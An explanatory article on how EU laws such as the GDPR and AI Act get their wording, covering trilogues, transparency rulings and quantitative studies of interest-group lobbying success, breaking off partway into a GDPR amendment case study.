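# How civil society coalitions changed EU technology law and what that predicts for AI rules

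## How an EU law gets its wording and who can change it

The European Union makes laws that bind companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. Two of these laws shape much of how Europe governs technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set the rules for handling personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of artificial intelligence and attaches duties to others. Companies lobbied hard over both laws, as did civil society organisations such as privacy campaigns, consumer associations and human rights charities. These organisations often work in coalitions, in which they agree on a list of demands, publish it as an open letter or a set of draft amendments, and divide up the work of persuading officials and politicians.

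Most disputes over an EU law are about its wording. One broad exception can make a ban ineffective. A duty stops being binding if lawmakers move it from the law's articles to its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front that guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who writes the text at each stage and whether outsiders can read the draft while it can still be changed.

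### From consultation to negotiating positions

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must then adopt the same text. The AI Act is a fairly typical example and took a little over three years from proposal to adoption.

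The Commission began the process in February 2020 by publishing a white paper on AI and inviting comments from the public. That October, national leaders asked it for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Officials drafted it out of public view, so outside groups had to make their case early, by answering the consultation, meeting the officials and sending evidence they could use.

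The drafting of the Commission's proposal attracts the least attention of any stage and may matter most. Laloux and Delreux's *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?* covers 278 EU laws adopted between late 2012 and late 2018, and traces each word, except very common ones, to the document where it first appeared. On average, 62% of the words were already in the Commission's proposal. Another 24% first appeared in the positions of both Parliament and the Council, 6% only in Parliament's, 3% only in the Council's, and 4% in the closed negotiations at the end. This method gives little weight to a five-word exception and misses rules that negotiators deleted. Still, most of a typical law's wording exists before campaigners have a text to amend, and most of what is added later was already in both Parliament's and the Council's drafts.

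Once the proposal is public, Parliament gives it to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiating team. For the AI Act, the internal market and civil liberties committees shared the work, with one rapporteur each. The two rapporteurs published a draft report in April 2022. Members then proposed thousands of amendments, and the rapporteurs negotiated with "shadow" rapporteurs from the political groups until they had compromises that could win a vote. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position, the text it would take into talks with the Council, on 14 June 2023.

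Parliament publishes the draft report, every amendment with the names of the members behind it, and the adopted position, but the shadow meetings are held in private. Ready-made wording is most useful to an outside group at the amendment stage, because a single sympathetic member can table it. Both companies and their opponents supply such wording. In *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, Horten (2013) noted how many of the GDPR amendments came from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and how sharply they were drafted. Websites such as LobbyPlag were then matching amendments with lobbyists' papers. Horten objected to automated lists of this kind because copied text is evidence of lobbying but doesn't show what the change would do.

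The Council prepares its own version in parallel. Its Presidency, which passes from one government to the next every six months, drafts the text. National officials comment on the drafts in a working party, the governments' ambassadors in Brussels settle what the officials cannot, and ministers adopt the position. *Documents*, a collection on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the parliamentary aide Kai Zenner assembled, contains drafts of the AI Act from the Slovenian and French Presidencies and four successive Czech proposals from between July and October 2022. Ministers approved the Council's position in December 2022.

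Outsiders usually see less of this work. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes an inquiry into the Council that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, began in 2017. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Council did not systematically record which governments had taken which position and routinely marked its drafts for internal use only. Campaigners who want to press their own government may therefore struggle to find out what it is arguing. Groups with members in several countries get round this by asking contacts in national ministries.

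### The trilogue and its four columns

The EU treaties allow Parliament and Council up to three formal readings to settle their differences. In practice they send negotiators to a trilogue, a closed meeting with the Commission at which the three agree the final wording. The treaties do not mention trilogues, but the institutions started holding them in the 1990s and found them faster. According to the European Ombudsman (2016), Parliament and Council agreed about 85% of laws at first reading in the 2009–2014 term, up from 29% two terms earlier. Del Monte gives 86% for 2019–2024, a term with 973 trilogue meetings.

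The rapporteur leads Parliament's negotiating team, which includes the shadow rapporteurs, and the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it. The Council Presidency negotiates for all the governments. The Commission formally mediates, but one expert cited by Del Monte thinks it often defends its own proposal. Staff settle technical points between the political meetings.

They all work from a table with a row for each piece of text and four columns. Here is one row from an invented law on face recognition in shops:

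| Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Council's position | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that uses face recognition shall display a notice at its entrance. | A shop that uses face recognition shall display a notice at its entrance and delete each face image within 24 hours. | A shop that uses face recognition shall display a notice at its entrance or on its website. | (blank until negotiators have a text) |

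Suppose a rights group wrote the 24-hour rule and persuaded a member of Parliament to propose it. Several things can then happen to it in the last column.

| Fate of the 24-hour rule | Compromise text |
|---|---|
| Adopted | "... shall display a notice at its entrance and delete each face image within 24 hours." |
| Moved to a recital | Article: "... shall display a notice at its entrance." Recital: "Shops should, where possible, delete face images within 24 hours." |
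| Narrowed by an exception | "... and delete each face image within 24 hours, unless the shop needs it to prevent theft." |
| Traded away | "... shall display a notice at its entrance." In return the Council drops "or on its website". |

With the recital, Parliament's team can report that the idea survived, but no authority could fine a shop for ignoring it. The exception weakens the rule more than it first appears to, because most shops would say they scan faces to prevent theft. Negotiators can also trade one row for another. Parliament may give up the deletion rule for something it wants more in an article fifty pages away, and the group that wrote the rule takes no part in that negotiation.

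Recitals can still matter when they settle what a word in an article covers. During the 2026 talks on amending the AI Act, the negotiators had preliminarily agreed to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to a Council of the EU (2026) note, the open question was how a recital should define "intimate parts".

Colours show how far negotiations on each row have got. In the Council of the EU (2023) note for the fifth AI Act trilogue, green rows held wording that the Presidency thought its instructions from the governments covered, and red rows had to wait for a deal on twelve political topics. The ambassadors had revised those instructions at three meetings since July, and Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported that they did so again on 1 December 2023. The position the Council had published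 a year earlier was therefore out of date.

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. The governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, two parliamentary committees on 13 February and the full Parliament on 13 March (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Lawyers and linguists then checked it, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. Members of Parliament may propose changes until their vote, but they rarely do because an amendment that passes reopens talks with the Council. Campaigns at this stage therefore ask them to accept or reject the whole text.

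### Who can see into a trilogue

Until the trilogues begin, campaigners can read at least the main texts and respond to them. After that, the text that matters is the compromise in the fourth column, which the institutions do not publish during the negotiations. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complains in its briefing *Transparency of the EU legislative process* that the public gets only the opening positions and the final result.

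EU law gives people a right to request trilogue documents. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, requested the tables from ongoing trilogues. Parliament handed over five of the seven it identified and removed the fourth column from the other two, arguing that disclosure would harm the negotiations. He sued and won. The General Court of the EU ruled that no general presumption of secrecy protects these documents, and that an institution may refuse access only if it shows a specific and foreseeable harm to its decision-making (*The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request*, 2018).

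Because the papers are released only "on specific request", someone has to know that a meeting took place, ask for its papers and wait 15 working days, which the institution can extend by another 15. In October 2025 the same court annulled another refusal, this time by the Council. But the court did not require the Council to publish such papers without a request, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court upholds Council’s decision not to publish directly legislative documents*.

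Parliament released the trilogue tables for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act only after the law had received final approval. Trilogues took place on 28 April and 6 May, and negotiators announced a deal on 7 May. In June, De Capitani asked for the tables from that spring's trilogues, his 27th request of this kind in just over three years (De Capitani, 2026). The Council gave the law its final approval on 29 June. On 6 July Parliament extended its deadline for answering him, and it released the tables after that. An earlier request would hardly have helped, since Parliament could have taken until well after 7 May to answer a letter sent on the day of the April meeting.

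The European Ombudsman had asked for less than the court later required. In *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016), she called on the institutions to publish trilogue dates, summary agendas, both opening positions and the names of the decision-makers present. She accepted that negotiators need room to bargain and that the four-column tables could be published only after the law was finished. Another inquiry, begun in October 2023, concluded that the Council and the Commission were still interpreting the exceptions to public access too broadly.

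Four-column tables, the working documents of trilogue negotiations, circulate freely among people with contacts, according to Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning's *Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making* (2021). They interviewed 100 people between September 2017 and January 2019, 55 inside the institutions and 45 outside. An assistant to a member of Parliament described lobbyists phoning everybody who had been in the room. Access depended more on having a Brussels office than on being a business or an NGO, although the Council was readier to volunteer information to business. Parliament's side also sent NGOs to lobby governments on points where the rapporteur wanted help.

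So once talks close to the public, access narrows to people who already have contacts. It narrows further near the end, when, one interviewee said, the institutions look for a deal among themselves without keeping lobbyists informed. It is less clear how much this hurts campaigners. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that social interests do better where the public is engaged and economic interests do better where lobbyists deal directly with legislators, which would give business the advantage in trilogues. But Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning's interviewees described strong NGO influence on Parliament in 13 of 24 instances, compared with 3 of 22 for business. These numbers are small and reflect people's impressions, and the study left out individual multinationals.

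Most other people first see the text when it leaks. The AI Act's 892-page comparison table leaked on 22 January 2024, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024). That was six weeks after the deal and eleven days before the ambassadors approved it.

### The people doing the lobbying

Rights groups campaign on privacy, equality and civil liberties, and they tend to ask for outright bans and for rights that individuals can enforce. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations from across Europe with an office in Brussels, coordinates many of their joint positions. Access Now and Amnesty International add international reach.

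Consumer organisations work mainly through BEUC, the Brussels umbrella body for national consumer associations. BEUC often signs the same letters as the rights groups, but it bases its arguments on product safety, unfair commercial practices and compensation.

Safety groups are newer to Brussels than rights groups, and there are fewer of them. They campaign on severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI. The best known in the AI Act debate is the Future of Life Institute, an American-founded non-profit that also runs the artificialintelligenceact.eu website. Safety groups focused mainly on the developers of the most capable models, while rights groups looked first at how police forces, employers and public offices use AI.

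DIGITALEUROPE represents technology firms and national industry bodies, while CCIA Europe's members include large American platforms. Trade associations like these need positions that all their members can accept, so they often ask for lighter duties and later deadlines.

Individual companies also lobby for themselves. The large American firms have offices in Brussels, while a smaller European developer may get further by talking to its own government. Companies compete with one another and each has its own idea of a good rule, as Horten pointed out about the GDPR.

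National governments are targets of this lobbying and also lobby each other. In most Council votes, a text needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, and four governments representing more than 35% can block it. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported in late 2023 that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Presidency's approach to foundation models, the large AI models on which other products are built. Because these three countries together have more than 35% of the population, their governments need only one more to block a law.

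### Success and influence

Suppose the invented face-recognition law passes with a storage limit of seven days. Whether the rights group did well depends on what would have happened without the law. If no existing rule limited storage, shops could have kept the images forever. The rule that would apply without a new text is called the reversion point. The group's lobbying success is how far the final text moves from that point towards what the group wanted. Here, seven days is most of the way from unlimited storage to the group's goal of 24 hours. When the EU amends an existing law, the reversion point is that law as it stands, so opponents of the amendment keep the current rules if negotiators fail to agree.

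Influence is the part of that success that the group's own actions caused. If several governments had wanted seven days all along, or a scandal at a supermarket chain had persuaded them, the group would have had success but little or no influence, though it would probably have issued the same press release. To tell the two apart, a researcher must work out what the law would have looked like without the group's actions, and much of the evidence for that comes from meetings without public minutes.

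## What studies of many EU laws found about who wins

One law can't show how campaigners usually fare, because a scandal or a friendly government may have decided the outcome. Political scientists have therefore measured lobbying success across many laws. In the fullest of these studies, *Interest group success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall found that citizen groups gained more from EU laws than business did. They define citizen groups as those whose cause has no direct link to their members' jobs, such as environmental, consumer and rights organisations.

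### Seventy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100

Dür and colleagues began with a random sample of 125 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. To leave out purely procedural texts, they included only proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned, with six exceptions. They then looked for the Commission officials who had worked on each proposal. They dropped 55 proposals, either because nobody had lobbied on them or because they could not find the officials or persuade them to talk, which left 70.

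In 95 interviews averaging 70 minutes, the officials named up to three issues per proposal on which lobbyists had disagreed, 112 in all. For each issue, the researchers drew a line from 0 to 100 and put the two groups that were furthest apart at its ends. The official placed the other groups, the Commission, the Council and Parliament on the line, then marked the final law and the reversion point, which was nearly always the existing rule. The officials placed 1,043 non-state actors, 651 of them companies or business associations, counting an organisation once for each issue it worked on. There were 461 different organisations.

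The score for each group on each issue is

s = |x − RP| − |x − O|

where x is what the group wanted, RP is the reversion point and O is the outcome. The first term is the group's distance from its goal if no law had passed, and the second is its distance from its goal under the law that did pass. A positive score means the law brought the group closer to what it wanted. Scores run from −100 to 100.

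One of the 112 issues was how much noise car tyres may make. Tyre and car makers opposed any tightening of the existing limits, so their position was 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for every type of passenger-car tyre, and their position was 100. Motoring associations were at roughly 50. The final law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on tyre width, which the official judged to be three quarters of the way to the environmental groups' position.

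| Group | Wanted (x) | Distance from reversion point (0) | Distance from outcome (75) | Success (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre and car makers | 0 | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Motoring associations | about 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Environmental groups | 100 | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The manufacturers could not have scored above zero here, since they already had what they wanted. More than a third of the business actors (228 of 651) were in the same position, wanting exactly what would have happened without a new law.

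### Citizen groups gained more, above all in open fights

Across all issues, citizen groups had a mean success of 25.16 and business had a mean of −1.82. If only changes of more than five points count, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors gained and 44% lost. Two circumstances changed the size of the gap.

| Mean success | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
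| All issues | −1.82 | 25.16 |
| Low conflict among groups | 9.57 | 15.76 |
| High conflict among groups | −8.65 | 28.13 |
| Parliament only consulted | 23.59 | 14.05 |
| Parliament decides jointly with the Council | −2.64 | 30.78 |

The figures for laws on which Parliament was only consulted are based on few cases, because 89 of the 112 issues fell under the ordinary legislative procedure. The GDPR and the AI Act also went through that procedure, so of the two conditions, only the level of conflict varies in technology law.

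Dür and colleagues measured conflict as the standard deviation of the groups' positions, which is 0 when all groups want the same thing and 71 when two groups stand at opposite ends of the line. In regressions that held constant factors such as a group's technical knowledge, the number of groups on its side, media attention and its distance from the Commission, business still trailed citizen groups by about 20 points. In the model that includes both conflict and Parliament's role, the coefficients imply that the two do equally well under the ordinary procedure when conflict is about 14. At the average conflict level of 37, business is about 23 points behind. On the 39 issues where citizen groups did not lobby, business averaged +7.74.

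Divisions within business do not explain the result, because business trailed whether it was united or divided. Companies and their associations often disagreed, but usually a small minority opposed a large majority. Dür and colleagues found serious splits on only 16 issues.

Dür and colleagues' explanation starts from what the Commission wants. It has little money to hand out, and by 2008 it had already removed most barriers to trade inside the EU, so it gains powers and staff mainly by proposing new regulation. It also dislikes failure, so it tends to propose laws it expects Parliament and the Council to accept. Of the 109 proposals it made under the ordinary procedure in 2010, 83 had become law by the time of the study and only three had lapsed or been withdrawn. Most of these laws regulated how companies do business, for example to protect consumers or the environment. Citizen groups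 wanted such laws, and the Commission and Parliament usually did too. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, the researchers wrote that business often lacked a "natural ally" at this stage of European integration.

This explanation makes it hard to know how much credit the campaigners deserve. Dür and colleagues concede that bargaining among the institutions could have produced the same laws without any lobbying, and they claim to measure only success. They add, correctly, that luck alone would not favour one type of group so consistently, but a shared outlook with the institutions would. Business still trailed by 19 points when they also held constant each group's distance from the Council and Parliament, so closeness to the institutions probably does not explain the whole gap.

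### The verdict depends on the baseline

The median positions give a rather different impression from the averages. On the 0–100 scale, where higher numbers mean more regulation, the median reversion point was 0. The median position was 27 for business, 38 for the Council, 70 for the Commission, 90 for Parliament and 100 for citizen groups. The median outcome was 50, more than twice as close to business as to citizen groups.

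Both statements are correct because they use different starting points. The table applies the same formula to each starting point and treats the medians as if they all belonged to one issue.

| Measure | Business (27) | Citizen groups (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome (smaller is better) | 23 | 50 |
| Success measured from the reversion point (0) | +4 | +50 |
| Success measured from the Commission's position (70) | +20 | −20 |
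| Success measured from Parliament's position (90) | +40 | −40 |

Citizen groups gained a great deal compared with the existing rules, while business roughly broke even. Compared with the Commission's position, business won back 20 points that citizen groups had seemed about to get. A campaigner who judges a trilogue by what Parliament gave up is using the last row as the baseline, and nearly any deal will look like a defeat by that measure.

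Dür and colleagues chose the reversion point because they wanted to score the whole legislative process. In their example, one group wants 20, another wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Each is 15 points from its goal, so a simple distance measure gives them equal scores. But if the reversion point was 20, the outcome moved 15 points away from the first group's goal and 15 points toward the second's. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several measures and found that verdicts on success depend on whether the measure includes a reversion point, and much less on exactly how it is included.

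The reversion point is the better baseline for measuring what a law changed. Studying the negotiations requires comparing drafts, because a group can lose every argument after the Commission's proposal and still score highly against the reversion point.

### Corporate Europe Observatory's objections

Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks and campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, criticized the study's data and interpretation in *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim that business is losing Brussels lobby* (2015). The three researchers replied point by point.

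One objection was that the scores are only the value judgements of officials who had a stake in the proposals. The researchers answered that they had interviewed officials across the Commission, from departments close to business and others close to NGOs. They had also compared 251 of the positions with what the groups wrote in public consultations and found high agreement (0.87, where 1 is perfect). This is good support for the scores given to the groups' positions, but weaker support for those given to the outcome and the reversion point, which the formula also uses. Consultation papers written before the law existed can't be used to check either of those.

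Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that companies rarely expect to stop a law and instead try to weaken or delay it. It objected that, on carbon dioxide limits for cars, the researchers had recorded the industry's goal as no binding target and the result as a draw. It said the car makers had won because they had weakened and postponed rules that were long overdue. The researchers replied that they had recorded what each lobbyist wanted, and that any lobbyist could look like a winner if judged only by what they later settled for.

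The reply is reasonable as a rule for coding, but the formula does not treat exaggeration evenly. On the median issue, the reversion point is 0 and the outcome is 50. A citizen group that would be happy with 70 but demands 100 still scores 50, because both distances grow by 30. A company that could live with 27 but demands no law scores −50 instead of +4. So if both sides ask for more than they want, business scores lower than it should, while citizen groups' scores stay the same. A reader who had worked in lobbying made a similar point in a comment on the researchers' blog post, writing that businesses treat lobbying as a negotiation in which "you ask for more than you expect", and that a business lobbyist has no interest in advertising a success. This is one person's experience, but Dür and colleagues did rerun the analysis without any group whose stated goal was the reversion point, and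 the result held. The rerun excluded companies that asked for no change, but not those that exaggerated by less.

The objection that most shaped the researchers' later work was that their data begin with the Commission's proposal, by which time business may already have kept unwelcome ideas off the agenda. Corporate Europe Observatory cited NGO estimates that three quarters of high-level lobby meetings at the Commission were with the private sector. It also pointed to the trade secrets directive, where companies wanted stricter rules and the Commission adopted their approach from the start. Dür and colleagues had accepted in the original article that they might be scoring only "the last chips on the table", but noted that business often flatly opposed the proposals in their sample, which would be odd if business had set the agenda.

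Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen returned to the question with case studies of chemicals, financial markets after the 2008 crisis, and trade negotiations. By studying whole policy areas, they could look for proposals that never appeared and for losses on one law that business recovered on another. In their summary, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, they reject both explanations but accept a third, that business does succeed on decisions that are not legislation, such as the EU's position in trade talks. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall also tested whether dealing with a friendly department of the Commission helps a lobbyist. Over more than 100 issues, friendly relations made a lobbyist's information more effective but explained little by themselves.

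*The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* (Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, 2019) concludes that business is no more influential than other interests. This claim is more modest than the 2015 article's, which was that business is less successful. The two claims are compatible because influence and success are different things. The later claim is easier to defend, and it still contradicts the idea that companies dictate EU law.

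### Does the type of group matter?

Two earlier studies of many issues had found that it does not. Christine Mahoney's *Brussels Versus the Beltway* (2008) compares lobbying in the EU and the United States. Heike Klüver's *The contextual nature of lobbying* (2011) covers 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. Klüver found that the relative size of the lobbying coalitions and the salience of the issue affected success, while the characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

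Klüver uses "coalition" to mean all the groups that want the same thing on an issue, whether or not they have ever spoken to each other (Voltolini 2013, reviewing Klüver's book *Lobbying in the European Union*). A consumer association and a software company that both oppose a clause belong to one coalition in this sense, even if they never sign a joint letter. Klüver's theory is that lobbying success depends mainly on supplying three things the EU institutions need, which are information, citizen support and economic power, and that the institutions respond to the total a whole coalition supplies (Klüver 2013). A small charity can therefore do well if it is on the same side as large companies or millions of voters.

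Klüver collected the groups' answers to the Commission's online consultations rather than interviewing officials. She used a program called Wordfish to place the answers on a scale according to how often they use each word. If some answers repeat "burden" and "flexibility" and others repeat "safeguard", the program will set them apart. She could then check whether the Commission moved towards a group between its initial position and its final output. The method handles thousands of documents, but Voltolini points out that it misses groups that lobby without answering consultations, and that it cannot show how a camp's resources had their effect.

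Dür and colleagues found no similar effect of camp size. In their data, sides with more groups did no better, or even slightly worse. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Klüver's theory weighs each camp by what it supplies, while Dür and colleagues counted the groups that officials remembered as prominent. The studies also use different baselines. Klüver starts from the Commission's initial position, and the table of medians above shows how much citizen groups' scores fall with that baseline. This could explain at least part of the disagreement over group type, although nobody appears to have applied both measures to the same laws.

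The effect of salience is less clear than that of conflict. Mahoney argues that on a prominent issue many groups press the same officials, who can't simply follow one of them, so any single group should find it harder to succeed. *Influence, affluence and media salience*, an article in the journal *European Union Politics*, argues that money helps most when the media pay little attention, so rich groups should gain most then. Dür and colleagues found no effect of media attention on success, but they had chosen nearly all their proposals because newspapers had mentioned them, so they had few obscure proposals to compare with the prominent ones. Their study supports a narrower claim, that business does worse when other groups get involved and want something very different.

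### Money and meetings

The imbalance is easiest to see in resources. In *David and Goliath*, Ruohonen (2019) searched the EU's register of lobbyists in June 2019 for organisations that declared an interest in privacy or data protection, and found 616 companies and business associations and 166 NGOs. The typical NGO had about as many lobbyists as the typical business and only a slightly smaller lobbying budget, but the business totals were far higher. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Amazon together reported spending about €19.5 million a year, slightly less than all 166 NGOs combined. With IBM included, the companies spent more than the NGOs.

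These budgets cover all of an organisation's EU lobbying, so they overstate what anybody spent on privacy. Much of the NGO money also belonged to groups concerned with patients or rare diseases. BEUC had the largest NGO budget, at about €2.7 million, while European Digital Rights and Access Now were further down among the 50 largest budgets. European Digital Rights led the NGOs in declared links to other registered organisations, with 15, but the European Banking Federation had 41. Ruohonen stresses that the register shows who could exert power but gives no evidence of its effect on laws. Together with the 2015 results, the budget figures suggest that citizen groups can do well with far less money as long as the institutions are on their side.

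Meetings are closer to the decision than money is, and newer work has tried to measure whether they help organisations get the changes they want. *Does Access Mean Success* (Logeart, 2024) studied 482 regulations that the Commission adopted between 2015 and 2023 without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The Commission publishes drafts of such texts for four weeks of public comment before adopting a final version. Logeart collected 129,153 comments, 8,319 of them from identifiable organisations, and checked whether the changes between draft and final text matched what each comment had asked for. She did this once with software that detects copied wording and once with the language model GPT-4. She then compared comments from organisations that had met Commissioners, their staff or heads of department with similar comments from organisations that had not.

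Access raised the odds of success by 22% to 29%, depending on the method. By the GPT-4 measure, about 13% of organisations' comments succeeded, and a 29% rise in the odds would increase that chance to roughly 16%. One to three meetings made no detectable difference, and the gains went to organisations with nine or more. Access to the Commission's President and Vice-Presidents helped more than access to ordinary cabinet staff. After a new Commission took office in December 2019, contacts with members continued to help only if those members stayed on. Logeart reads this as a sign that personal connections matter more than the information lobbyists bring, though she calls the evidence suggestive.

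Business associations had more access than NGOs. Organisations that had held a meeting wrote 46% of business association comments and 37% of NGO comments. Business associations were also more successful when Logeart measured success by shared wording, by 35% to 24%, but the gap shrank to 15% against 13.5% when she used GPT-4 to judge it. Many of the successful comments she read had led to an exemption for one sector or a later starting date, in some cases by ten years. Such changes are small on a 0–100 scale but can be worth a great deal to the company concerned.

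This result fits the conditions attached to the 2015 finding, although the two appear to conflict. The regulations Logeart studied are technical and attract little attention, and Parliament does not vote on them. Dür and colleagues expected business to do at least as well as its opponents in those circumstances. A rights group's win in a law such as the AI Act may therefore be less secure than it looks if the Commission fills in the details afterwards.

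### Matching lobby papers to parliamentary texts

Logeart's method depends on having a draft and a final text with a comment period in between. Parliament's work is messier, and programs that look for copied wording, as LobbyPlag did with the GDPR amendments, miss lobbyists' ideas that members have reworded. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) tried to match meaning instead. They collected nearly 49,000 position papers from 2,558 associations, unions and NGOs, along with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. Language models summarised the papers and speeches, and rewrote each amendment as a sentence that a lobbyist seeking it might have written. Another program then scored how close the meanings were.

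Texts can be similar yet take opposite sides. One speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, closely resembled a position paper against it because both covered the same topics. The researchers therefore added a step to remove pairs that contradict each other. They checked the results against retweets between members and lobby groups, and against the meetings that some members must publish. Given one pair with a known link and one without, their best methods ranked the linked pair higher a little more than three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. Amendments were better than speeches at picking out the closest links to groups that members had met, while speeches worked better for retweets.

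Overall, groups working on social causes and the environment matched members on the left, while technology, farming and pharmaceutical lobbies matched members further to the right. A match shows only that a member and a group agree, and Suresh and colleagues warn against reading it as influence. They left out individual companies because these seldom publish position papers. Their method can help a researcher find amendments worth a closer look, but the researcher still has to find out whether the position paper or the member's opinion came first, and whether the wording survived the trilogue.

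### When the proposal loosens existing rules

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period when the Commission was mostly adding regulation. Suppose it instead proposes to weaken a duty that companies already have. On a scale from 0 (no duty) to 100 (the existing duty), the reversion point, meaning what applies if no new law passes, is now 100. Rights groups want to keep the duty (100) and companies want to abolish it (0). The Commission proposes 30, and after a long campaign the final law is at 60.

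The rights groups score 0 − 40 = −40, and the companies score 100 − 60 = 40. The groups have pulled the text 30 points back from the Commission's proposal, which may well be excellent lobbying, but the formula still gives them a heavy loss. Like the tyre makers, they can now score zero at best.

Dür and colleagues argue that the side seeking change has the advantage, because the Commission picks proposals that it expects to pass and works to get them through. They use the same reasoning to explain why business wins in trade policy and why it did well when the EU was building its single market, since in both cases business and the Commission wanted the same change. When a law loosens existing rules, the theory predicts that business will gain on average and citizen groups will lose, even if the groups are as skilful and popular as before. It also predicts that rights groups will try to delay,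 because the old rule survives if talks fail, while companies will need a deal.

Another possible explanation for the 2015 results is that citizen groups did well because they had public sympathy and support in Parliament, rather than because they wanted change. If so, they should be able to defend existing rules about as well as they once won new ones. The 2008–2010 data can hardly separate the two explanations, because business was so often the side defending existing rules. A law that loosens rules, such as the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, provides a better test. If most such proposals pass close to what companies asked for, the advantage belonged to whoever wanted the change. If rights groups regularly keep the final text near the old rule, even though the Commission wants to move it, the type of group mattered. Parliament complicates the test, since its median position in the 2015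 data was 90, close to the citizen groups. If a majority in Parliament favoured loosening, citizen groups would no longer have the ally that the theory says they relied on, and they could lose for that reason alone.

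## What happened to the GDPR amendments

Dür and colleagues would expect citizen groups to do well on a law like the GDPR, since the Commission proposed to tighten existing rules and Parliament had an equal say. The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which was the reversion point, meaning the law that would have stayed in force if the proposal had failed. Each country had written the directive into national law in its own way, and enforcement was weak. Britain's data protection authority, for instance, could fine a company £500,000 at most.

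The case is unusually well documented. Members of Parliament leaked the papers that lobbyists had sent them, campaigners matched those papers with amendments, and researchers later compared both with the four versions of the law: the Commission's proposal of 2012, Parliament's position of 2014, the Council's position of 2015 and the final text of 2016. Some phrases can be traced from their source to the stage at which they dropped out.

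### The Commission's proposal

The Commission consulted the public in 2009 and 2011, before drafting the GDPR, and most contributors represented private interests. For *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), Ocelík, Kolk and Irion obtained all the lobby documents from both consultations through a freedom of information request. They analysed them with a structural topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document each topic takes up. In the first consultation, firms tried to settle what the law would include and leave out. In the second, they engaged more with the specific interests of other stakeholders. The method identifies what firms argued about, but not whether officials agreed.

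In the doctoral dissertation *The Politics of Datafication*, Hildén (2019) compared position papers with each version of the GDPR and found the Commission's proposal closer to the positions of privacy advocates than to those of business. One reason was that the Commission's justice department wrote the proposal. That department also ran the secretariat of the Article 29 Working Party, where the national data protection authorities met, and had been reading the authorities' opinions for years.

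The proposal of 25 January 2012 required companies to obtain explicit consent where they relied on consent, to collect only the minimum data they needed, and to make the most protective settings the default. They would have to report any data breach to the authority within 24 hours. Privacy organisations could complain on people's behalf to the authorities, which could fine a company up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The proposal also included a right to be forgotten. EDRi welcomed the proposal as a first step, while DIGITALEUROPE complained of "useless paper trails".

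### Copy and paste in the committees

In early 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian student campaigning against Facebook's use of data, compared MEPs' amendments with papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) and the European Banking Federation. He found dozens of amendments that seemed to repeat the papers word for word, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. That February he launched the website LobbyPlag with the journalist Richard Gutjahr and the data journalism company Open Data City.

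LobbyPlag published the data behind its matching. For every change proposed in a lobby paper, the team recorded the Commission's text, the lobbyist's text, the exact words inserted and deleted, and the part of the law concerned. A second file listed each match between one of these proposals and a member's amendment, so readers could compare the two themselves.

One example is AmCham EU's definition of "pseudonymous data", or data in which a code replaces the person's name. AmCham EU defined them as data that "cannot be attributed to a data subject without the use of additional data". Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* traces the definition through the legal affairs committee, where two centre-right members, Klaus-Heiner Lehne and Marielle Gallo, tabled it unchanged. In the internal market committee, the British Conservative Malcolm Harbour and a Polish colleague tabled a broader version,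 which would have let companies also treat data as pseudonymous if they judged that tracing them to a person took a "disproportionate amount of time, expense and effort".

Other copied changes were much smaller. One turned the duty to appoint a data protection officer from "shall" into "should".

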